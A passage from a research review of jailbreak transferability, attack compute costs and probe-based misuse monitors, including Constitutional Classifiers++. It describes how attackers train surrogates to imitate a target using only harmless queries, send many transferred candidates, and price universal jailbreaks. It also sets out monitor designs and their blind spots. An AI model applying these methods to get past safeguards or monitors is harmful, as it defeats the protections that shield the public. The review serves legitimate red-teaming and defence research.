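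Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the attack on 13 open models. They measured how much each string raised the success rate over the same requests without it, so requests a model would have answered anyway did not count as transfer. Strings found on the 2023 paper's surrogates worked on some targets, but the average gain was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and one version of Starling-7B, which their developers had trained on preferences between answers. Strings did not transfer reliably between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 in either direction.

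Some of these strings barely worked on the model they were optimized on. On the 13B Llama 2, they raised the attack success rate by an average of only 4 percentage points. An attack that weak has little effect to transfer, so the failures may reveal more about the search method than about strong attacks. Meade and colleagues say only that the method does not reliably find transferable strings. They don't claim that no such strings exist. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They give the results on closed models little weight, since a provider may have patched a model against known attacks or added filters that outsiders can't see.

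### Strength and similarity

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied which jailbreaks transfer, and between which models. They applied 33 known jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts, and collected ten responses to each prompt from 20 open models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. A judge scored every response from 0 to 1 for how helpful and harmful it was.

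They defined a prompt's strength on a model as the average of its ten scores, and its success as the highest of the ten. A prompt that scores 0.8 every time has a strength of 0.8, while one that scores 0.8 once and 0 nine times has a strength of 0.08, but both have a success of 0.8. They counted a prompt as working on the target if its highest score reached 0.5. This rule is lenient, because a prompt that works on one run in ten on average will pass it about 65 percent of the time. For each pair of models, they then calculated the AUC for predicting success on one from strength on the other, and averaged the two directions.

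To measure how similar two models are, they used 10,000 harmless prompts, so that refusal would not affect the result. They took the last token's activations about 80 percent of the way through each model. For every prompt, they found the 100 other prompts with the closest activations, and compared the two models' lists:

similarity = neighbor links found in both models / neighbor links found in at least one

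Here is an invented example with two neighbors per prompt instead of 100:

| Prompt | Neighbors in model A | Neighbors in model B | In both | In at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bake bread | Bake a cake, cook soup | Bake a cake, grow wheat | 1 | 3 |
| Write a poem | Write a song, write a story | Write a song, write a story | 2 | 2 |

The similarity is (1 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.6. Because the measure compares lists of prompts rather than vectors from different models, it works even when a single probe could not read both models' activations.

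No highly similar pair of models showed weak transfer. Attacks also transferred well between some dissimilar models, so a defender can't assume that an attack developed on a very different model will fail. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) proposes that developers of image classifiers test with both similar and dissimilar surrogates, and the same advice seems sensible here.

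The evidence is thinner than the 380 ordered pairs formed by twenty models suggest, because both measures give the same value in either order and only 190 pairs are distinct. Angell and colleagues found a tighter relation among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six models are that large, and three of them are 70B Llama models. Similar models also tend to come from the same developer, who may have used the same refusal training, and this could produce both the similarity and the transfer.

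The AUC may also reflect differences between methods. Some of the 33 methods probably work badly on almost every model, and separating those from the better ones would raise the AUC for any pair of models. An attacker who searches with one method needs to know whether strength predicts transfer among that method's own prompts, which is a harder test.

### Training a closer surrogate

Angell and colleagues tested whether similarity causes transfer by making a surrogate more similar to its target. They trained the surrogate to imitate the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and mixed in refusals the surrogate had written so that it would keep refusing harmful requests. The target never received a harmful request during this training.

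The similarity rose most, from 0.28 to 0.42, with Gemma-2-27B as the target and Qwen2.5-14B as the surrogate. The two models' lists had shared about 44 of every 100 neighbors and now shared about 59. Two unrelated lists would share about one. In the other two pairs, the similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12.

In all three pairs, prompts that were strong on the trained surrogate then worked better on the target, whether they came from the fixed collection of jailbreaks or were newly optimized on the surrogate. The experiment is more convincing than the correlation because the surrogate and the target came from different developers and the surrogate was not trained on any of the target's refusals of harmful requests. The result also fits the earlier finding that two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 often responded similarly to the same opening sentences.

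Similarity probably doesn't fully explain the gains in transfer, because it rose quickly and leveled off while the gains followed a different curve. The team suggests that measuring similarity at one layer misses other relevant changes. Fine-tuning can also weaken or strengthen the surrogate's own refusals, which changes which prompts count as strong on it. Training another surrogate on an unrelated model's answers would show how much of the gain depends on imitating the target.

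If the result extends to closed models, a provider can't prevent this kind of preparation by watching for harmful requests, because the attacker sends only harmless ones. Angell and colleagues recommend separate classifiers outside the model, which developers can update without retraining it. But they attacked only open models, so they have not shown how well such a surrogate would work against a commercial service.

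### Prompts found with a probe

Collu and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether prompts found by probe-guided search work on other models. They tried the prompts from each search on the other two models. The table gives the success rates for the linear probes.

| Prompts found on | Scorer | On Llama-3.2-3B | On Qwen3Guard-4B | On Qwen-3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Starting text only) | None | 34% | 4% | 0% |
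| Llama-3.2-3B | AutoDAN's own | – | 34% | 15% |
| | Probe, layer 1 | – | 42% | 30% |
| | Probe, layer 2 | – | 24% | 11% |
| | Probe, layer 10 | – | 17% | 10% |
| | Probe, layer 14 | – | 17% | 14% |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | AutoDAN's own | 61% | – | 15% |
| | Probe, layer 1 | 48% | – | 10% |
| | Probe, layer 2 | 73% | – | 37% |
| | Probe, layer 10 | 81% | – | 36% |
| | Probe, layer 17 | 55% | – | 20% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | AutoDAN's own | 66% | 27% | – |
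| | Probe, layer 1 | 32% | 5% | – |
| | Probe, layer 10 | 74% | 50% | – |
| | Probe, layer 32 | 59% | 29% | – |

Prompts found on the two Qwen models transferred better when the search used the layer-10 probe instead of the ordinary scorer. The gap was 8 to 23 points across four comparisons, and three of the four gaps exceed the margin of error of about 12 or 13 points. The 27B result is the most interesting because the layer-10 search had succeeded slightly less often than the ordinary one on the 27B model itself. Prompts from that model's layer-1 search transferred no better than the starting text.

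The order reverses on Llama, where prompts from the layer-1 search transferred best and those from the layer-10 search worked on the 4B Qwen model half as often as those from the ordinary search. These results poorly fit Collu and colleagues' suggestion that early and middle layers contain information about refusal that is less specific to one model, while later layers are more closely tied to how that model writes.

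Another comparison suggests that chance has a large effect on these results. At layer 17 of the 4B model, the linear and neural network probes had nearly the same accuracy, but prompts from the linear probe's search worked on Llama 55 percent of the time and those from the neural network's search worked 74 percent of the time. Some of the gaps between layers may therefore also come from randomness in individual searches. Repeating each search several times would show how large that effect is.

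It is also unclear whether the probe's forecasts explain the high transfer rates for layer 10. On the two small models, the search succeeded just as often when it kept the prompts the probe rated worst. The prompts from those reversed searches would make a useful comparison. If they transferred equally well, the forecasts would not explain the high rates.

All three targets in this test were open models with at most 27 billion parameters. Even among them, the choice of target mattered more than the choice of scorer. Ordinary AutoDAN prompts from the 27B model worked on Llama 66 percent of the time, but those from Llama worked on the 27B model only 15 percent of the time. A similarity score is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this difference. Llama is easier to jailbreak, since even the starting text worked on it 34 percent of the time.

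### Trying one prompt or many

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested whether the gradient-based attack transfers from a much smaller surrogate to Qwen3-8B, an open model standing in for a closed one. Their list of models gives Tulu3-8B-DPO as the surrogate, but they almost certainly used Qwen2.5-0.5B, which their results, tables and figures all give. The difference matters because the attack succeeded within ten steps on 99 percent of HarmBench requests for the small Qwen model, compared with 52 percent for the Tulu model.

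On Qwen3-8B, the resulting prompts succeeded on 15 percent of requests in HarmBench and 6 percent in JailbreakBench, a similar collection. The success rate rose over the first few steps and then leveled off. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that the quality of the prompts and the target's robustness limit the success rate, and that more computation would not raise it.

That conclusion is too strong for a search of at most ten steps, when the standard configuration has 500. The attacks also normally stop at the first success. If the transfer test followed the same rule and stopped once an attack worked on the surrogate, most searches would have ended early, and a larger budget would have changed nothing. The plateau would then show only that attacks succeed quickly on a weak surrogate.

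An attacker can also get more out of a search by trying more of its prompts. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of transferring an attack. One-shot transfer sends the target only the surrogate's best prompt, while multi-shot transfer sends every candidate from the search, up to 240 for each request. The ranges below cover three surrogates used separately, and the last column is for a search guided by the average score from all three.

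| Closed model | One-shot | Multi-shot | Multi-shot, surrogates combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2–4% | 10–18% | 36% |
| o1-preview | 10–14% | 6–30% | 56% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12–18% | 54–66% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 28–42% | 78–94% | 86% |

These models date from 2024, so the rates are out of date, but the differences between the columns are still informative. A surrogate that is poor at picking a single prompt that will transfer may still produce a pool that contains one. Combining surrogates helped on Claude and o1-preview, the hardest targets, and made little difference on the other two.

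With 240 attempts, though, even a nearly useless set of prompts can look effective. If each candidate had an independent one in 300 chance of working, at least one would succeed for 55 percent of requests. To show that the surrogate's scores help, the team would need a control with the same number of candidates written without any scores. The test also used only 50 requests. With one surrogate, success on o1-preview fell from 10 to 6 percent when the team tried all the candidates, even though the full set should include the best one. That is a difference of two requests, and o1-preview may answer the same prompt differently each time.

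One-shot transfer needs a probe that ranks the right prompt first, while multi-shot transfer needs only a good pool of prompts. But multi-shot transfer sends the provider many failed attempts, so the provider may notice the attack and close the account.

### Closed models in 2026

Two studies tried attacks from open surrogates on newer closed models. In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Qwen2.5-14B as the surrogate and built two sets of prompts. For the "stable" set, they searched for high scores that small changes would not disturb, and for the "sensitive" set, they favored points where small changes moved the score a lot. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) ran an automated search on gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, then took 40 attacks that had received the highest harm rating there and replayed them on closed models.

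| Developer | Model tested with the Qwen prompts | Stable set | Sensitive set | Model tested with the gpt-oss attacks | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.7% | 21.3% | Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 25.5% | 40.3% | GPT-5 | 70.0% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 38.2% | 56.8% | Gemini 3 Flash | 70.0% |

Transfer to closed models therefore still happened in 2026, and in both studies the Claude models resisted it best. The rates on the right are not comparable with the others because they cover only attacks that had already worked fully on the surrogate, and they count any response with a harm rating of at least 4 out of 5. Responses with the top rating were much rarer, at 7.5 to 22.5 percent on these three models. The surrogate also served as the judge. GPT-5 and Gemini had equal rates, so even if GPT-5 is vulnerable because it shares a developer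 with gpt-oss, that would not explain the result on Gemini.

*ContextualJailbreak* attributes Anthropic's lower rates to its safety training. Filters around the model could have the same effect, and testing through a public interface can't distinguish the two. Wu and colleagues leave the question open.

A bigger problem is that neither study reports how often the closed models would have answered without the optimized attack, so we can't tell how much the attack contributed. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), images optimized on a 7B surrogate succeeded 26 percent of the time on GPT-5, but the rate was already 24 percent with no attack. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate was 20 percent with the attack and 30 percent without.

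Wu and colleagues do give a baseline for their open models, where the starting prompts succeeded between 6 and 43 percent of the time before any optimization. On two of these models, the 11B Llama 3.2 and GLM-4-9B, the stable set did worse than the starting prompts. Some of the success on the closed models may likewise come from the starting prompts rather than from the surrogate.

The two sets also challenge the idea that stronger attacks transfer better. The stable set succeeded 72 percent of the time on the surrogate itself, compared with 48 percent for the sensitive set, but the sensitive set had the higher transfer rate on all 45 other models. Angell and colleagues found the opposite, but mostly for a fixed collection of jailbreaks that nobody had tuned to the source model. A search that heavily optimizes one model's score may find attacks that work well on that model because they exploit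 quirks other models lack.

This explanation is plausible, but the 45 targets are not independent tests of it, because all of them received the same two sets of prompts. Some of the transfer rates are also odd. On the 32B Qwen2.5, the transferred sets reached 48 and 65 percent, while the better of the two sets optimized on that model reached 26 percent. Prompts optimized on a surrogate should rarely work better than prompts optimized on the target itself, so the two kinds of rate may not be directly comparable.

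The choice of surrogate probably matters more than small differences in how the search scores its prompts. In the open-model tests of *ContextualJailbreak*, attacks found on gpt-oss-120B worked on the 20B version 72 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent in the other direction. Attacks found on an 8B Qwen model almost never worked on gpt-oss-120B. Attacks found on a 70B Llama model worked on the 20B gpt-oss only 8 percent of the time, so size alone doesn't explain the pattern. Attacks seem to transfer better from a surrogate that is hard to jailbreak, perhaps because the easy tricks have already failed on it.

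For probes, that points to the 27B model in Collu and colleagues' study, where the starting text never worked and layer-10 prompts transferred well. They did not try those prompts on a closed model. A fair test would send the closed model the starting text, the plain requests, and equal numbers of prompts from the probe-guided search, the ordinary search and a search that selects at random.

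## What does an attack cost with and without access to the model's internals?

On an open model that is easy to jailbreak, attacks that only send prompts need far less computation than attacks that use the model's internals. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran three attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, and the gradient-based one took 10 to 18 times as much computation as the other two. A probe could narrow that gap by reducing the computation needed to score candidate prompts. But anyone who can run a probe on a model usually has its weights, and can often remove its refusals without searching for a prompt.

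### Why success rates at a fixed number of attempts mislead

Papers on jailbreaks usually report the share of requests an attack breaks within a fixed number of attempts. That share depends heavily on the number, as it did in the transfer tests with up to 240 attempts per request. If each attempt works with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one success in K attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^K

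In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, each 100 times and with no attack. A language-model judge still counted half of the requests as successes.

The number of attempts can also change which attack looks best. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks on Llama-3.1-8B using 200 requests. After five calls to the model, a tree search over rewritten prompts had succeeded on 60.5 percent of requests, while a method that retries the request with random changes to the text had succeeded on 43.5 percent. After 100 calls, the random method led by 96.0 to 91.5 percent. That 4.5-point gap is about as large as the margin of error, but the tree search had clearly lost its early lead.

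*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that, even at equal query budgets, the usual success rate counts a success on the first query the same as one that uses the whole budget. The paper proposes discounting slow successes. In its experiments, though, every success keeps at least 80 percent of its value, so the discount only slightly separates attacks that need few queries from those that need many.

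Attempts also differ in how much computation they take. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) plots success rates against tokens per query and finds that some attacks with similar success rates use very different numbers of tokens. One step of the gradient-based attack scores 128 candidates, while a template attack places the request in a ready-made text and sends it once.

### Counting the computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore measure cost in FLOPs. Running a model once over a text takes about

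C = 2 × N × L

where N is the number of parameters and L is the number of tokens. The 2 is there because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. For each attempt, they add up the cost of every model involved:

- Templates: target writes a response + judge reads it
- Refinement: the same + attacker's model rewrites the prompt
- Gradient-based: the same as templates + target scores 128 candidates + gradient calculation, which they count as three more passes

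They use these figures to calculate the compute to 50 percent risk, which is the average computation used per request by the time at least half of the requests have produced a harmful response. Suppose each attempt takes 10 units of computation, and four requests succeed on the first attempt, the second, the fourth and never. Half have succeeded after two attempts. By then the attacker has used 10 units on one request and 20 on each of the other three, an average of 17.5. The computation per success is twice that, or 35 units, because only two of the four requests have succeeded.

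The measure is a little coarse because Ehghaghi and colleagues checked success only after 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 attempts. An attack that passes 50 percent success on the third attempt is therefore recorded as needing four attempts. An earlier study, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), interpolated between iterations to smooth out such jumps.

### Three attacks compared

The table gives the compute needed to reach 50 percent risk on HarmBench, in TFLOPs (trillions of FLOPs). The gradient-based attack needs white-box access, and the other two need only black-box access. For Tulu 3, the rows show one model at successive stages of training.

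| Model | Gradient-based | Refinement | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 174 | 34 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 400 | 39 | 23 |
| Qwen3-4B | Not reached | 31 | 21 |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189 | 45 | 25 |
| Tulu 3 8B, trained on example conversations | Not reached | Not reached | 52 |
| Tulu 3 8B, then on preferences | 521 | 80 | 41 |
| Tulu 3 8B, then by reinforcement learning | 504 | 72 | 26 |

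The gradient-based attack takes twenty times as much compute on the largest Qwen2.5 model as on the smallest, while templates take 2.8 times as much. Much of the difference comes from where the compute is used. Nearly all of the gradient-based attack's compute on a large model goes through the target, so the total rises with the target's size even if the larger model is no harder to jailbreak. Most of the compute for a template attempt goes to the judge, which stayed the same size. Success rates are better evidence of resistance. After ten steps, the gradient-based attack's success rate fell from 99 percent on the smallest model to 73 percent on the largest, while the rate for templates fell only from 99 to 94 percent.

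Safety training made some attacks harder and others easier. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra reinforcement learning for safety. That training increased the computation needed for refinement by about 40 percent and for templates by 16 percent, but it also raised the success rate of the gradient-based attack from 36 to 67 percent. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the training used natural-language prompts, which the strings from a gradient-based attack don't resemble. That could explain why the training didn't help against this attack, but not why it made the model more vulnerable. On Tulu 3, the two later stages of training reduced the computation needed for every attack. The computation needed also varied with the topic of the request. On Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, templates needed about five times as much for requests about harassment as for those about cybercrime.

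The exact figures are uncertain. At the token lengths the paper reports, a single template attempt on a 7B model should take 31 to 40 TFLOPs, yet the table gives 23 TFLOPs for reaching 50 percent risk. The judge probably processed fewer than the reported 1,800 to 2,200 tokens, because Ehghaghi and colleagues cut the text they gave it to 2,500 characters plus instructions. The judge also made mistakes. In the paper's example of successful refinement, the prompt had become a harmless question about sharing open-source software, but the judge marked the harmless answer as unsafe. Errors like this make refinement appear to need less compute than it does.

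The choice of judge can affect an attack's measured success rate more than the choice of attack does. Nguyen and colleagues tested a translation-based attack that succeeded 96.0 percent of the time according to a check for refusal phrases, but 2.7 percent according to their language-model judge. They reviewed 50 of the responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The attack would need about 36 times as many attempts per success under the language-model judge as under the refusal check.

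The gradient-based attack also compares better with refinement on models that refuse more firmly. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) gave attacks larger budgets and counted the FLOPs each one used. On Llama-2-7B, the gradient-based attack succeeded on 36 percent of requests and refinement on 4 percent. A random search over tokens, which needs no gradients, reached 82 percent. In a smaller test on the same model, that search used a median of about 34,000 TFLOPs, or 85 times the gradient-based attack's figure on Qwen2.5-7B. Their FLOP count assumes no reuse of earlier computation, so the two totals aren't strictly comparable, but a gap this large suggests that a test limited to ten steps mostly measures how a model handles easy attacks. "Not reached" in the table means only that ten steps weren't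 enough.

### What a probe could save

The same accounting can estimate what a probe would save, although Ehghaghi and colleagues didn't test one. Take a 7B target and a search that scores 128 candidates of 100 tokens each, gets one response of 250 tokens, and has an 8B judge read 2,000 tokens. Scoring with the full model costs

2 × 7 billion × 12,800 = 179 TFLOPs

A probe a quarter of the way through the model needs only a quarter of that.

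| Part of one step | Full model scores (TFLOPs) | Probe scores (TFLOPs) | One template attempt (TFLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 179 | 45 | 0 |
| Response | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Judge | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Total | 215 | 80 | 36 |

The probe cuts the total by 63 percent. In general,

share saved = scoring's share of the cost × share of the layers skipped

which here is 0.83 × 0.75. Even a free scorer would leave the 36 TFLOPs for the response and the judge. If the judge read only 1,000 tokens, the total would fall from 199 to 64, a saving of 68 percent. The saving is smaller when scoring takes up less of the search or the search needs more steps, as in the AutoDAN timings on the 27B model.

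Each step with the probe still takes 2.3 times the resources of a template attempt. If a template works 10 percent of the time, a probe-guided step has to succeed about 23 percent of the time to be equally efficient. Without the probe, the step would have to succeed 61 percent of the time. Matching the efficiency of templates is hard on a model they often break, but an attacker soon runs out of templates, while a search can keep producing new prompts.

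Results from He and colleagues suggest that templates can quickly become less effective. One set of eight handwritten templates succeeded on an average of 90.7 percent of requests across four open models and GPT-4o. In a test on newer closed models, with different requests and a stricter judge, the same set succeeded on 33 percent of requests for GPT-5 and 11 percent for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

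### Attackers who have the weights

An attacker who has a model's weights can change the model instead of the prompt. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) includes fine-tuning among its attacks, since further training can undo a model's tendency to refuse. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research group FAR.AI, notes that attackers can also interfere directly with how an open model generates its response. After a change like this, the model may answer harmful requests as written, so the attacker doesn't need to search for a new jailbreak prompt for each one.

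This is a good reason not to treat the effort a prompt search takes as a measure of how hard it is to misuse an open model. Someone who wants harmful answers from Qwen2.5-7B can pick the easiest method available, which is unlikely to be a gradient-based search for a prompt. Access to the internals adds options without removing any, so it can't raise the minimum effort an attacker needs.

Prompt search still matters for attacks on other models, because an attacker can't install altered weights on a company's servers but can send the company's model a prompt found using an open-weight surrogate.

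Developers also need prompt searches to test their own models, because testing a version with its refusals removed wouldn't show what users could get from the deployed model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), one advantage of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for failures, is that they can design custom inputs to find a system's worst behavior. The report also warns that finding no failures doesn't mean the risk is low, particularly when testers have limited access or resources. A developer can train a probe on the model it wants to test, without relying on transfer from another model, and use any computation it saves to test more requests.

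### Calls, dollars and human effort

FLOPs are hard to count for closed models because outsiders generally can't tell how much computation a response takes. He and colleagues count calls to the target instead. They argue that adding all computation together hides an important difference between models. Attackers can query their own surrogate freely, but commercial services limit queries and may warn, restrict or suspend accounts that send many harmful ones.

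Counting only calls to the target, on the other hand, leaves out computation on the attacker's own model. The most successful attack that He and colleagues compared needed an average of 3.9 target calls per request, but it made many more calls to the attacker's own model. A probe saves computation on the surrogate but doesn't necessarily reduce target calls, so this count may not show the savings.

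Timm and colleagues estimated the cost of jailbreaking flagship models in July 2026. They combined known techniques at random and looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning combinations that worked on at least 75 percent of requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Finding one cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one in any single domain would cost more than $14,200, if one existed. These results apply only to their method, which left out searches that adapt to the target. They expect adaptive searches to work better against the strongest models but cost much more.

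In their cost model, as in the worked example, the cost of screening limits how much it can save. The simulated attacker first tries each combination on eight requests and runs the full test of 103 only if at least half succeed. On Gemini, this cut the median cost across domains from about $3,300 to $393. Screening on 30 requests instead raised the cost to $979, because screening had itself become a major expense.

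These prices leave out the work of building the tools and the skill of the people using them. An experienced tester put together 500 combinations by hand, and 385 of them were universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, compared with 63 of the 1,000 random ones. On Gemini, the counts were 231 and 18. The tester's combinations were 12 times as likely to work on Grok and 26 times as likely on Gemini, but the prices are for the random search and don't include the tester's time. The FLOP counts for ready-made templates are also low because they leave out the work people did to write them.

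A probe needs training data before the search begins, and collecting it takes compute. *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* labeled 5,234 prompts by the model's actual responses. By the worked example's figures, generating and judging that many responses would take about 186,000 TFLOPs. The probe saves 134 TFLOPs per step, so it would need nearly 1,400 steps to save that much, or about 70 requests at 20 steps each. Labeling prompts by their source takes much less compute, because the model only has to read them. With source labels, the probe would make up the compute spent on a dataset the size of Collu and colleagues' in about 100 steps, though these labels are less useful for predicting refusals.

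### The quality of the answers

A jailbreak can also make the model's answers worse. Nikolić and colleagues call this loss the jailbreak tax:

tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

They measured the tax with questions that have known answers, such as math problems, after training or instructing models to refuse them. Accuracy counts only the questions that the jailbroken model answered. The tax was small for some attacks but reached 92 percent for those that rewrite the request heavily. One of these was the refinement method that used only 39 TFLOPs on Qwen2.5-7B. If an attacker has no use for wrong answers, a 92 percent tax means that each useful answer takes 12.5 times as much compute.

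More capable models lose less of their performance when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five benchmarks of biological knowledge and scientific reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1 percent of its normal score, while Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning at maximum effort, lost 7.7 percent. That would raise the cost of a useful answer by about half for Haiku and 8 percent for Opus. All 28 jailbreaks used fixed templates, some with encoded text, so the study doesn't show whether the loss from jailbreaks made by refinement has also fallen.

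## How do defenders use the same predictors, and do they hold up?

A company defending its own model avoids most of the computation that limits a probe-guided search. It already runs the model to answer the user, so a probe can read the existing activations with almost no extra computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

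The company can also see the probe's scores, and outsiders can't. Suppose a monitor blocks anything with a harm score above 0.5, and an attacker's rewording lowers the score from 0.88 to 0.62. An attacker who could see the scores would know the rewording helped and build on it. An outsider sees only two blocked requests, and has to keep sending more until one gets through, at the risk of losing the account. Outsiders do get a hint about what set off the monitor when it cuts off a reply partway. None of this protects an open model, because its users can run it without the monitor.

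### Detecting harm instead of refusal

A refusal predictor would make a poor jailbreak monitor because the model doesn't refuse when a jailbreak works, so an accurate predictor gives a low chance of refusal just when defenders need a warning. Monitoring probes therefore look for harmful content, which is harmful whether or not the model refuses. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, and a later experiment shows why monitor designers need to distinguish them.

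Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained harm probes on eight open chat models. They then fine-tuned the models on harmless data, such as everyday instructions and math problems, and applied the probes unchanged to the 138 resulting models. In 84 of these, the share of harmful requests the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points after fine-tuning.

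The old harm probes still detected harmful requests in every model when applied at the last token of the user's request, even in a model that answered 92 percent of those requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, where Collu and colleagues apply their refusal probes, the harm probes missed a median of 39 percent of harmful requests in the 84 models with weakened refusals. The more harmful requests a model had begun to answer, the further its internal states for those requests had shifted toward the harmless side.

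Fine-tuning disturbs this last token in general, so Cao and colleagues ran a control probe for whether a request was long or short. In the models with weakened refusals, the length probe kept 58 percent of its original separation between the two classes, while the harm probe kept 38 percent. In the other models, the length probe kept 72 percent and the harm probe kept 87 percent. A harm probe at the end of the prompt evidently measures, in part, whether the model is about to refuse, so it can fail when the refusals it is supposed to back up fail.

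The AUC did not reflect this. It stayed above 0.98 in every model because harmful requests still scored higher than harmless ones. But many harmful requests had dropped below the old threshold, and a new threshold would have caught most of them. A provider that fine-tunes a monitored model should therefore recheck the threshold or read the probe at the end of the user's request. However, Cao and colleagues tested plain harmful requests, and a jailbreak might disturb that earlier reading too.

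### A probe as the first stage

Constitutional Classifiers++ is Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its predecessor had one classifier for the prompt and another for the reply, and attackers got past it by making each look harmless by itself. The newer classifiers judge the prompt and reply together, as what Cunningham and colleagues call an exchange.

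The monitor must produce a score after every token so that it can stop a harmful reply while the model is still writing. The team trained the probe on its average score (w·h + b, before the sigmoid) over 16 consecutive tokens, to keep one odd token from triggering the monitor. The deployed system instead uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

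The training labels cover whole exchanges, which creates a second problem. A harmful exchange may begin with several innocent paragraphs, and ordinary training would make the probe suspicious of them. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weighted the penalty at each token:

weight at token t = e^(average score at t) / (sum of e^(average score) over all tokens)

If the averages at three points in a harmful exchange are −3, −1 and 2, the weights are about 0.01, 0.05 and 0.95. Nearly all the penalty depends on the third point, so rating the opening as harmless adds little to it. In a harmless exchange, the same formula puts most of the penalty on the point where the probe came closest to a false alarm.

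When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system runs a second classifier, built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score

If the probe's score is 1.5 and the classifier's is −3, the weighted total is 0.825 − 1.35 = −0.525, so with a cutoff of zero the reply would continue. A false alarm from the probe only triggers a second check, so the team could set the probe's threshold low. In a trial on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05 percent of all exchanges.

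Simple arithmetic accounts for the saving. An earlier version used a small classifier instead of a probe as its first stage. It cost a third as much to run as the second classifier, and it passed on about 10 percent of exchanges. If running the second classifier on one exchange costs 1, the average costs are:

- Small classifier first: 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43
- Probe first: 0 + 0.055 = 0.055

Adding the probe cuts compute about eightfold. Cunningham and colleagues' headline figure is a 40-fold reduction, but that compares the final system with a single large classifier running on all traffic. More efficient classifiers and the two-stage design had already cut compute by a factor of 5.4 before the team added a probe.

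The company also paid outside testers to attack each system with eight questions about weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of them.

| System | Computing cost | Traffic flagged | Testers' attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | 100% | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
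| Two stages, no probe | 27.8% | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Two stages, with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system. None of their attacks got it to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

The vulnerability counts are too small to rank the systems. If the final system were exactly as vulnerable per attempt as its predecessor, testers would have found one vulnerability or none about 15 percent of the time. The systems also protected different models, and the team changed some of the questions and rewards along the way. Expert testers outside the bounty program did find attacks that worked across the questions for the two-stage version without a probe, using automated tools and considerable effort. The results do show that the system needed much less compute with the probe, without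 an obvious loss of protection.

The final system's flag rate of 0.05 percent also looks less impressive beside the other systems in the table. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with the 0.38 percent that Anthropic reported for its earlier system in 2025, but their own version of that earlier system flagged 0.073 percent. The two versions in between flagged less than the final one. The probe may be responsible for part of that increase, because it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

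A probe also makes different mistakes from a separate classifier. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe alone did nearly as well as the Haiku-based classifier, and averaging their scores worked better than either. Averaging two separate classifiers helped much less. Those two classifiers' rankings of the attempts were also more correlated than the rankings from the probe and the Haiku-based classifier. This may be because a probe uses the protected model's internal representations of the text, while a separate classifier has to process the text from scratch.

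In the deployed system, though, the second classifier can correct only the probe's false alarms. It runs only on exchanges that the probe flags, so an attack that the probe scores as safe gets past both.

### Inputs the probe hasn't seen

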